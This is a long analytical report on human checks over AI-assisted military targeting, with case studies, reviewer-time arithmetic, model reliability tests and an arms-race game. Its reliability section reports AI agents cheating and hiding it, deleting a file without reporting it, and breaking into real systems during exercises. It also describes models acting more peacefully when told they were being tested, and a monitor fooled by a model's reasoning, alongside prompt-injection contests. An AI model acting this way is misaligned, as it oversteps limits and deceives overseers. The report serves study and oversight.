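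A check is useful only if the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. Imagine that software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones prevents 40 wrongful engagements but misses 95 valid targets, which is worthwhile if a wrongful engagement is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed target. A reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten at random also misses about 95 valid targets but prevents only about five wrongful engagements, and one who approves everything only adds delay.

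More accurate software makes the reviewer's job harder to justify. If only ten of the 1,000 targets were wrong, the careful reviewer would prevent eight wrongful engagements but cause 99 valid targets to be missed.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to do nothing because it gave no alert. The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable.

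In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) explain why hurry encourages automation bias. People under pressure rely on quick, intuitive thinking, which gives most weight to the information in front of them. They can see a list of recommended targets on the screen, but the reasons to doubt one of them may be in a file nobody has opened. The recommendation also acts as an anchor, keeping later judgements closer to it than they would otherwise be.

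Reliable software can make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

### West Point cadets and the general public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested future officers for both faults. At West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 cadets judged in May 2025 whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. They had to go by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

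After five practice rounds, everyone had ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. People first gave their own answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and had either been tested extensively or was still being tested. The advice was wrong about half the time, at random.

| | Cadets | Public |
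|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept own answer when the AI's advice was right (coded as "algorithm aversion", easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The study's text also gives lower overall rates of changing answers, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar. Cadets also paid more attention to how good the adviser was likely to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

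The cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remains in the last row's estimates, which adjust for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets' 3.9 per cent represents only 20 rounds.

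The figure of about 45 per cent for algorithm aversion is probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, or about 520 rounds, and the percentages are based on 516. The count must therefore include nearly every round with AI advice. A cadet who was right from the start, received correct advice and kept the answer would count as rejecting the advice. The conclusion that aversion is much more common than automation bias is therefore doubtful. The comparison of how often each group followed wrong advice does not have this problem.

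Real reviewers may do worse than the cadets did. In the experiment, participants answered before they saw any advice, whereas a Maven user may see a yellow box around a truck before forming an opinion. The advice was also wrong so often that an attentive participant might have learned to doubt it. None of the participants had been reviewing targets for eleven hours or had a superior waiting for the next one.

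The public sample comes from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. In that larger group, people were especially likely to change their answers when the adviser was well tested. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and people who knew most were better at judging when to trust it.

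This suggests that a short course on AI could make an officer's judgement worse before more training makes it better. But the West Point comparison doesn't confirm the curve. Cadets knew more about AI than the public, but once Kahn and colleagues allowed for whether someone was a cadet, knowledge of AI no longer predicted who would follow bad advice. Military training, practice at the task or the kind of person who goes to West Point could explain the difference between cadets and the public equally well.

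### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its two crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile because of the way it was flying. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising threats, with little on spotting false alarms. Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

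The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Sailors had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a military transponder code, but data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing and sending a civilian code.

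Kahn and colleagues present this as a crew rejecting a machine's correct identification. The Navy's investigation supports a slightly different account, in which the crew expected an attack and misread accurate data under stress. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. This is closer to a problem with how the ship displayed the data than to distrust of the machine.

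Telling crews to trust their computers less might have saved the Tornado but could not have saved the airliner, because in that case the computer was right. Another source of information would have helped in both cases. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the airliner to be no threat.

### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegations of rubber-stamping concern Israel's bombing of Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The magazines +972 and Local Call, relying largely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, described two decision-support systems. Gospel recommends targets, mainly buildings, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

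According to the reports summarised by Amoroso and colleagues, automation raised the number of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. One officer compared the work to a factory and complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, checking only that the target was male. About one in ten of those marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. Just Security adds that operators reportedly often treated the system's output as if it were a human decision.

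The army rejected this account in 2024. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike.

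| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses Gospel and Lavender in its targeting work | The army and the press | Established, though they disagree about what Lavender does |
| Targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day | Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, in a 2023 interview | An official claim about output, with no evidence of quality |
| Reviews took about 20 seconds | An anonymous officer | Disputed |
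| About 10 per cent of people marked were errors | Anonymous officers | Unconfirmed |
| Superiors rewarded volume | An anonymous officer | Unconfirmed |

If the 20-second review did happen, what the officer checked matters more than how long it took. Checking that a target was male would reveal that a militant's wife was carrying his phone, but not that the man was a policeman with a name similar to a militant's. Most of the alleged errors would therefore have passed however carefully the officer looked.

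If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much doubt to accept. A reviewer who correctly applies a loose standard will approve many wrong targets even without automation bias. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel breached the duty to take precautions, and that accepting a known 10 per cent error rate made unlawful strikes virtually certain. That conclusion depends on disputed reports. It also needs a comparison with the alternatives, since every method of choosing targets has some error rate and the legal test is what else was feasible.

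### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier reports gave a toll of at least 175. The attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war (95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026).

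On 7 March President Trump said that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school, ProPublica reports. Pentagon investigators soon preliminarily concluded that American forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and a sports facility, and that both strikes were war crimes (Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

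The Pentagon's own findings are harder to assess. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress pressed it to release the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published them, and Bloomberg had reported that officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

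Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from unnamed people. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said military records still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Planners missed the analyst's note, and the computer systems involved did not exchange data.

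AI appears to have passed on the error. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg described a human decision informed by Maven and did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision.

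Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who go further and hold people responsible. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt the target. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab in a series of mistaken American strikes, including one that killed at least 42 people at an Afghan medical facility in 2015, two years before the Pentagon started Project Maven.

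The outdated record is the best-supported explanation, since separate news reports agree on it. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is less certain because it comes only from Bloomberg's sources. Human approval did not prevent the mistake, but nobody outside the inquiry knows whether a slower staff working without Maven would have found it.

On 16 September, the day before the UN mission announced its finding, a human rights body of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The five people listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes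 and a university. Their warning is expert opinion, not testimony from people who took part in the Minab strike. The strike supports their warning, but the known failure there was poor information more than haste. An extra hour would not have helped anyone who only reread the same record.

Global Security Review defends the existing process, in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and a commander decides and remains responsible. This fairly describes how the process should work, and it involves more than one person clicking a button. But extra reviewers add little protection when they all rely on the same database entry.

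### How many cases a reviewer can check

The time available for each case is simple to calculate. If *n* reviewers each have *T* minutes and must deal with *N* cases, the average time per case is

*t* = *nT* / *N*.

The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed them, so the staffing and review times here are invented. Ten reviewers working six hours each would have 3,600 minutes, or 3.6 minutes per target. If comparing old and new satellite images, searching public maps and reading analysts' notes takes 30 minutes per target, those ten people could properly check 120 targets. Checking all 1,000 in the same six hours would take 84 people.

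If the software then doubles its output and nobody adds reviewers, the average falls to 1.8 minutes, even if no one orders the staff to be less careful. A commander who wants to protect review time can fix *t* at 30 minutes and accept a limit of 120 targets a day until more reviewers arrive. Reviewers also have less time than the average when targets arrive in bursts. If half of the 1,000 targets arrive in the first hour, the ten reviewers have 72 seconds for each.

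Reviewers can save time by fully checking only the risky cases. A radar on an empty hill needs less attention than a building in a town. But somebody has to sort the cases first, and the school in Minab might have been classed as low-risk because records listed it as a military site.

### What makes a check real

Time helps a reviewer only if they can check information the machine did not use. If the records in the invented example are wrong for five of the 1,000 sites, a reviewer who consults only those records will find none of the errors, whether they have three minutes or three hours. A reviewer who looks at recent images and catches 80% of the errors will find four and miss one.

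Axios reports that the House bill of July 2026 would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI. That wording may be too weak, because the outdated record of the school was presumably a non-AI source too, and a commander could have complied by checking Maven's recommendation against it. The rule would be stronger if commanders had to use evidence the software hadn't already relied on.

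Some recommendations are hard to check even with time and other sources. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that people who double-check a model's work can catch every mistake, particularly when its conclusion rests on thousands of pieces of data. A reviewer can still test the conclusion itself, for instance by asking whether children have been going in and out of the building.

Reviewers also need training in when to doubt. The cadets' results suggest that people can use information about how well a system has been tested, so reviewers should at least know its error rate on the kind of target they are reviewing. An army can measure whether the training works by adapting a method from airports, which insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A targeting staff could plant known schools and clinics among genuine targets in practice lists and count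 how many of each the reviewers reject. Those two rates determine whether a check does more good than harm. The test would also show whether a 99 per cent approval rate is due to excellent software or inattentive reviewers.

A reviewer must be able to refuse without being penalized for it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that officers can blame the AI if they follow a bad recommendation, but will take the blame themselves if they override the machine and that turns out badly. Counting approvals as productivity makes this imbalance worse. Commanders could instead credit reviewers for finding errors, and make refusing a target no more work than approving one. Kahn and colleagues add that orders can cause the same harm as automation bias. If procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault.

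The most effective checks may come before a target appears on a screen. Kahn, writing alone, argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to control how people use AI, because they can impose testing, doctrine and rigorous training. They could also put an expiry date on their records, so that no site enters a target list until someone has compared it with recent images. In Minab, this rule would have required someone to look at the school in the years before the war, when there was no hurry. Amoroso and colleagues want states to set requirements for design, training and clearly assigned responsibility in a treaty or, failing that, in military manuals.

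### What the checks cost

Supporters of faster AI can reply that such checks use up the time the software was meant to save. Amoroso and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear early warning. A missile may arrive less than 30 minutes after launch, and AI might detect it sooner. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so leaders would have to verify the warning. If AI saves five minutes and verifying its answer takes six, leaders have less time to think.

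How serious this objection is depends on why time is short. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time shortages that come with the task from those that commanders create. The crew of the Gravely had only seconds because a missile was approaching. If the anonymous officers are right, Israel's reviewers had only seconds because their superiors wanted more targets. In that case, slower reviews might have meant fewer strikes without putting the reviewers' lives at risk.

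A rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes is a harder case, because it will be gone before a 30-minute check is finished. A commander can decide in advance what may be attacked, where and on what evidence, and leave the operator to make a short check, such as whether civilians are near. This gives people less control over the individual strike than a full review would, and some civilians may die as a result. But requiring a full review would let some launchers escape and fire again.

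The objection is much weaker for fixed buildings, which don't move. At an assumed $1,000 each per day, the 84 reviewers in the example would cost $84,000 a day, while a single Tomahawk costs roughly $2 million. Finding enough trained analysts is harder than paying them, and a force that starts a war with too few will have to strike fewer targets at first or check each target less well.

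## How reliable AI models are under wartime conditions

How much checking a force needs depends partly on how often its models are wrong. In his January memo, Hegseth treats delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" but estimates neither risk. Tests published since late 2025 provide some of the missing evidence, but most concern language models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. For example, a language model's record in war games does not help predict whether a drone will recognise a tank.

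### Unfamiliar conditions, deception and unintended shortcuts

A model learns patterns from its training data, and its accuracy can fall when conditions change. Suppose image-recognition software is right 95 per cent of the time on familiar scenes and 60 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones. If one in ten test images is unfamiliar, it scores about 92 per cent. Suppose a war then begins, and smoke, snow and camouflage make six in ten images unfamiliar. Its accuracy falls to 74 per cent.

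Language models may have to reason about a war that began after their training ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examines how models reasoned about the early stages of the 2026 Middle East war, using only the information available at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous questions involving several parties. At first they expected the war to be contained quickly, and only later described escalation and exhaustion. Many human analysts may have made the same mistake.

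An enemy can also cause errors on purpose, using decoys to fool cameras or text to fool language models. A captured document, for example, might contain an instruction to leave a certain base out of the model's summary. The AI security company Gray Swan holds contests in which people attempt such attacks. In one, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and no model "came out clean", Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026. In a broader contest in November 2026, 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

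A model that resists all but 0.3 per cent of attacks is still poorly protected against someone who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Few enemies could send 1,000 messages to a model on a classified network, but an enemy could plant text in documents, web pages or radio traffic that the model will read.

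Even when no enemy interferes and nothing unexpected happens, a model can fail by pursuing its task in a way nobody intended. Its instructions or training may reward a result without ruling out bad ways of reaching it. For example, an officer might tell an agent to clear the backlog of unreviewed targets by morning, and the agent might mark them all as reviewed without reviewing them.

### Language models in war games

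*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that put five language models, much weaker than today's, in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated at first, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models had similar results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear superpower in a dispute over an issue such as an alliance, scarce resources or the survival of its regime. On every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

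| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical (battlefield) nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. The only exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The 95 per cent figure may be too high, because it seems to include every action at or above the level of tactical use, including threats of a strategic strike. Claude's explanation in one game described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

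GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline, which is the result most relevant to the argument about speed. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. An army that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

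To imitate accidents, the simulation also sometimes replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that side. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign, well short of all-out war, in the other. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

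These rates are not a forecast, partly because Payne's prompts described one leader as risk-tolerant and told some players that they might not get another opportunity. No people played the same games for comparison.

How often models choose nuclear options also depends on the format of the test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a single decision in each of 76 escalation scenarios, with real countries in the leading role. The study was done for CSIS and Scale AI, a company that builds military planning software. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Z.ai's GLM. Nearly all were threats, and no model chose actual use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Payne's games instead gave models many chances to escalate against an opponent who did the same.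 A model with a 5 per cent chance of going nuclear on each turn would have a 56 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of those games.

Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so an officer who asks twice may get two different recommendations. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could be a bias or a reasonable view of North Korea's position, and the study's design cannot distinguish between them.

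In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts gave high or low values for the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models' ratings afterward, mainly because the chance of success had less influence.

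This does not prove that the models behaved differently because they detected a test, since the sentence may also have worked as an instruction to consider human values. But if a model can easily detect a buyer's tests, it may behave more peacefully in them than it will when advising a military staff.

### Which targets the models chose

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) is a benchmark of a more routine military decision, the choice of targets. It simulated an air conflict over 14 turns among six unnamed countries, all run by the same model in each game. Each model played 30 games, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. On each turn a country could take three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations and ports, and five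 on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

Drinkall counted the civilian and dual-use strikes and gave each type of target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | About a third | About a sixth | About two-thirds |
| Civilian strikes per run | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
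| Dual-use strikes per run | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 22 | 23 | 37 |

Llama also performed worst when measured by the deadliest single strike in each run. The region made little difference to how often models hit civilian targets.

In each run, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices. Picking at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models avoided civilian targets most of the time. But the list labelled the targets plainly, so the civilian strikes they did make were not cases of mistaken identity. Deliberately bombing a hospital full of patients is a war crime even if the other 251 choices are lawful. Dual-use strikes are harder to judge, because many would be legal if the military gain were large enough.

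All three models are badly out of date, and the long list of strikes may have encouraged them to attack. Drinkall had no human players to compare the models with. The rise in expected deaths over time is still worth testing on current models, because a planning agent may work on the same campaign for days.

### Mistaking the real world for an exercise

Accidents during testing provide stronger evidence about recent models. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that their environment was simulated and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

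Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to the models' belief that everything was simulated, which they had stated in their written reasoning. In a fuller assessment in September 2026, it concluded that they had discounted considerable evidence to the contrary. When it reran part of Claude Mythos 5's case with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Pursuing the task seems to have distorted how the model interpreted the evidence.

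Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but continued in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no aims beyond the assigned task.

In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is large, but the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replica. Nobody yet knows how well the result applies to real systems.

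Armed forces already know how easily people confuse exercises with reality. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the US missile-warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers asked the military for fighters, the reply was "Is this real-world or exercise?"

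A model that mistakes a war for an exercise could do real damage while treating it as harmless, or ignore a real attack, while the opposite mistake could lead it to recommend retaliation for an attack that never happened. An enemy might plant signs of an exercise to encourage the first mistake. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but this is less reassuring for an armed force, which may give that order.

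A force can reduce the danger by keeping exercises on separate networks and blocking any action against a system that is not on an approved list, rather than relying on the model to tell an exercise from a real operation. A second AI that reads the first one's reasoning is a weaker safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that the harm was not real, though Anthropic's newer live monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

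### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

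Across 25 such scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, if a headquarters gave agents 1,000 tasks a day, the best model would cheat on about eight and the worst on 628.

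Hegseth's 30-day rule would therefore have very different effects depending on the model. Newness alone is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen was listed only six days before Neon but cheated more than twice as often. The scenarios were not military, and Epoch's tests of office tasks found that a model that rarely cheats can still do poor work. Cheating is hard to manage when the model also hides it. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

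### Teams in which no agent takes responsibility

The Pentagon's Agent Network project will presumably use several agents together, and testing each one alone may not reveal how they behave as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. No program could both catch nearly all the cases and stay within the budget, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

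When Claude Mythos Preview agents worked as a team of one manager and eight programmers, the software they wrote detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than software written by a single agent. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the model's team did only 3 points worse on safety than the single agent. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

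In the sepsis task, most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, as each agent looked after its own part. Teams tested the whole program less often, and agents who noticed harm were less likely to fix it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with the power to change anyone's work. A military team of agents might need the same arrangement, though the study covered only Claude models and no military tasks.

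### How often people get it wrong

People also misread unfamiliar scenes, fall for decoys and leave problems to someone else. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian harm incidents in the research Sullivan cites. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle.

Neither figure is an error rate, because neither includes the targets that people identified correctly. Fifty misidentifications would be an error rate of 5 per cent in 1,000 strikes, but 0.5 per cent in 10,000. In the early Maven tests, which do allow a direct comparison, the analysts made fewer than half as many errors as the software, but the software has changed a great deal since then.

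Payne cites a 2024 experiment on escalation in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now old. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, a far better record than the models had in Payne's games. But Payne points out that the world has seen few nuclear crises, so luck may explain part of that record.

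### Whether delay is the greater danger

The threshold used earlier for engaging a target also applies to fielding a tool. If the tool fails in a fraction *f* of its tasks, using it now is better than going without it while testing continues, as long as the harm from a failure is less than (1 − *f*) / *f* times the benefit of a success.

If Gray Swan's cheating rates were also failure rates in war, a commander should use the best model at once unless a failure does more than 124 times as much harm as a success does good. For the worst model, the limit is about 0.6 times. Hegseth's claim could therefore be right when a good model summarises supply reports but wrong when the same model chooses targets. The claim would be wrong even for many routine tasks if the model fails more often than it succeeds.

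Simulations cannot establish the real value of *f* because they do not show how often a war will produce unfamiliar scenes, how an enemy who has studied the model will deceive it, or whether tired officers will follow its advice. The public tests may also be weak evidence about versions that companies have adapted for classified work.

An army could collect better evidence while continuing to use its existing methods. It could run a new model alongside its staff during real operations and record the model's recommendations without showing them to anyone deciding on a strike. Investigators could later compare the staff's choices and the model's recommendations with what was actually at each site, including sites that neither had chosen. That would give error rates for the staff and the model on the same cases, but it would not show how an enemy would adapt once the model's advice began to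 influence strikes.

How long testing should last depends on the fault. A few dozen runs would expose a model that cheats half the time. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 runs in which it never happens. Computers can do many runs at once, so writing realistic cases may take longer than running them. Anthropic's tests before release did not predict the break-ins because none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and another month of the same tests would probably not have helped.

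## Does a rival's speed force a state to give up human control?

A government may accept that human checks prevent mistakes and still drop them because it fears an opponent that has none. The argument is that if the slower side loses, every state must delegate decisions to AI once one state does. The strength of this argument depends on what each side gains and risks by being faster.

### A game between two states

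Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human checks on their weapons or drop them. In this table, a higher number is a better outcome, and A's result comes first:

| | B keeps checks | B drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps checks | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops checks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its checks, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. So A drops its checks whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by keeping their checks. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep the checks doesn't help, because each state does better by breaking it even when it is sure the other will keep it.

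Suppose instead that a state that drops its checks while the other keeps them gets 2 rather than 4. A does best by copying B, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if B keeps its checks and 1 instead of 0 if B drops them. If *q* is the probability that B keeps its checks, A's average result is 3*q* from keeping its own and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from dropping them, so keeping them is better when *q* is above one half. Both states can now keep their checks indefinitely, but they may also drop them if each suspects the other will, although neither wants to.

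People who say that a rival's speed leaves no choice are assuming that a state scores 4 if it alone drops its checks. The true score depends on how much the speed is worth and how much harm accidents do. Suppose both states start at 3, and any state without checks has accidents that take 1 point from each side. When only one state drops its checks, the slower one loses 2. If the faster one gains 2, its score rises to 4, but if it gains nothing, its score falls to 2. A government planning to attack may gain a lot from being faster than its rival, while one that only wants to avoid defeat may gain very little.

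More costly accidents change the game again:

| | Speed brings a large gain | Speed brings no gain | Accidents are very costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to each side of one state's accidents | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gain to the faster side | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss to the slower side | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result of dropping checks alone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Result of keeping checks alone | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Result for each if both drop them | 1 | 1 | −3 |
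| Best choice | Drop | Copy the rival | Keep |

When accidents would be very harmful, a state should keep its checks even if its rival has dropped its own, because the state's accidents would make a bad situation worse.

The game is crude, since real governments don't know these numbers and can choose a different level of control for each task. Being able to choose by task also weakens the argument for delegation, because a rival's faster missiles are a reason to let a ship's gun fire by itself but not to stop having people check strikes on fixed buildings.

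### Accidents as a danger that rivals share

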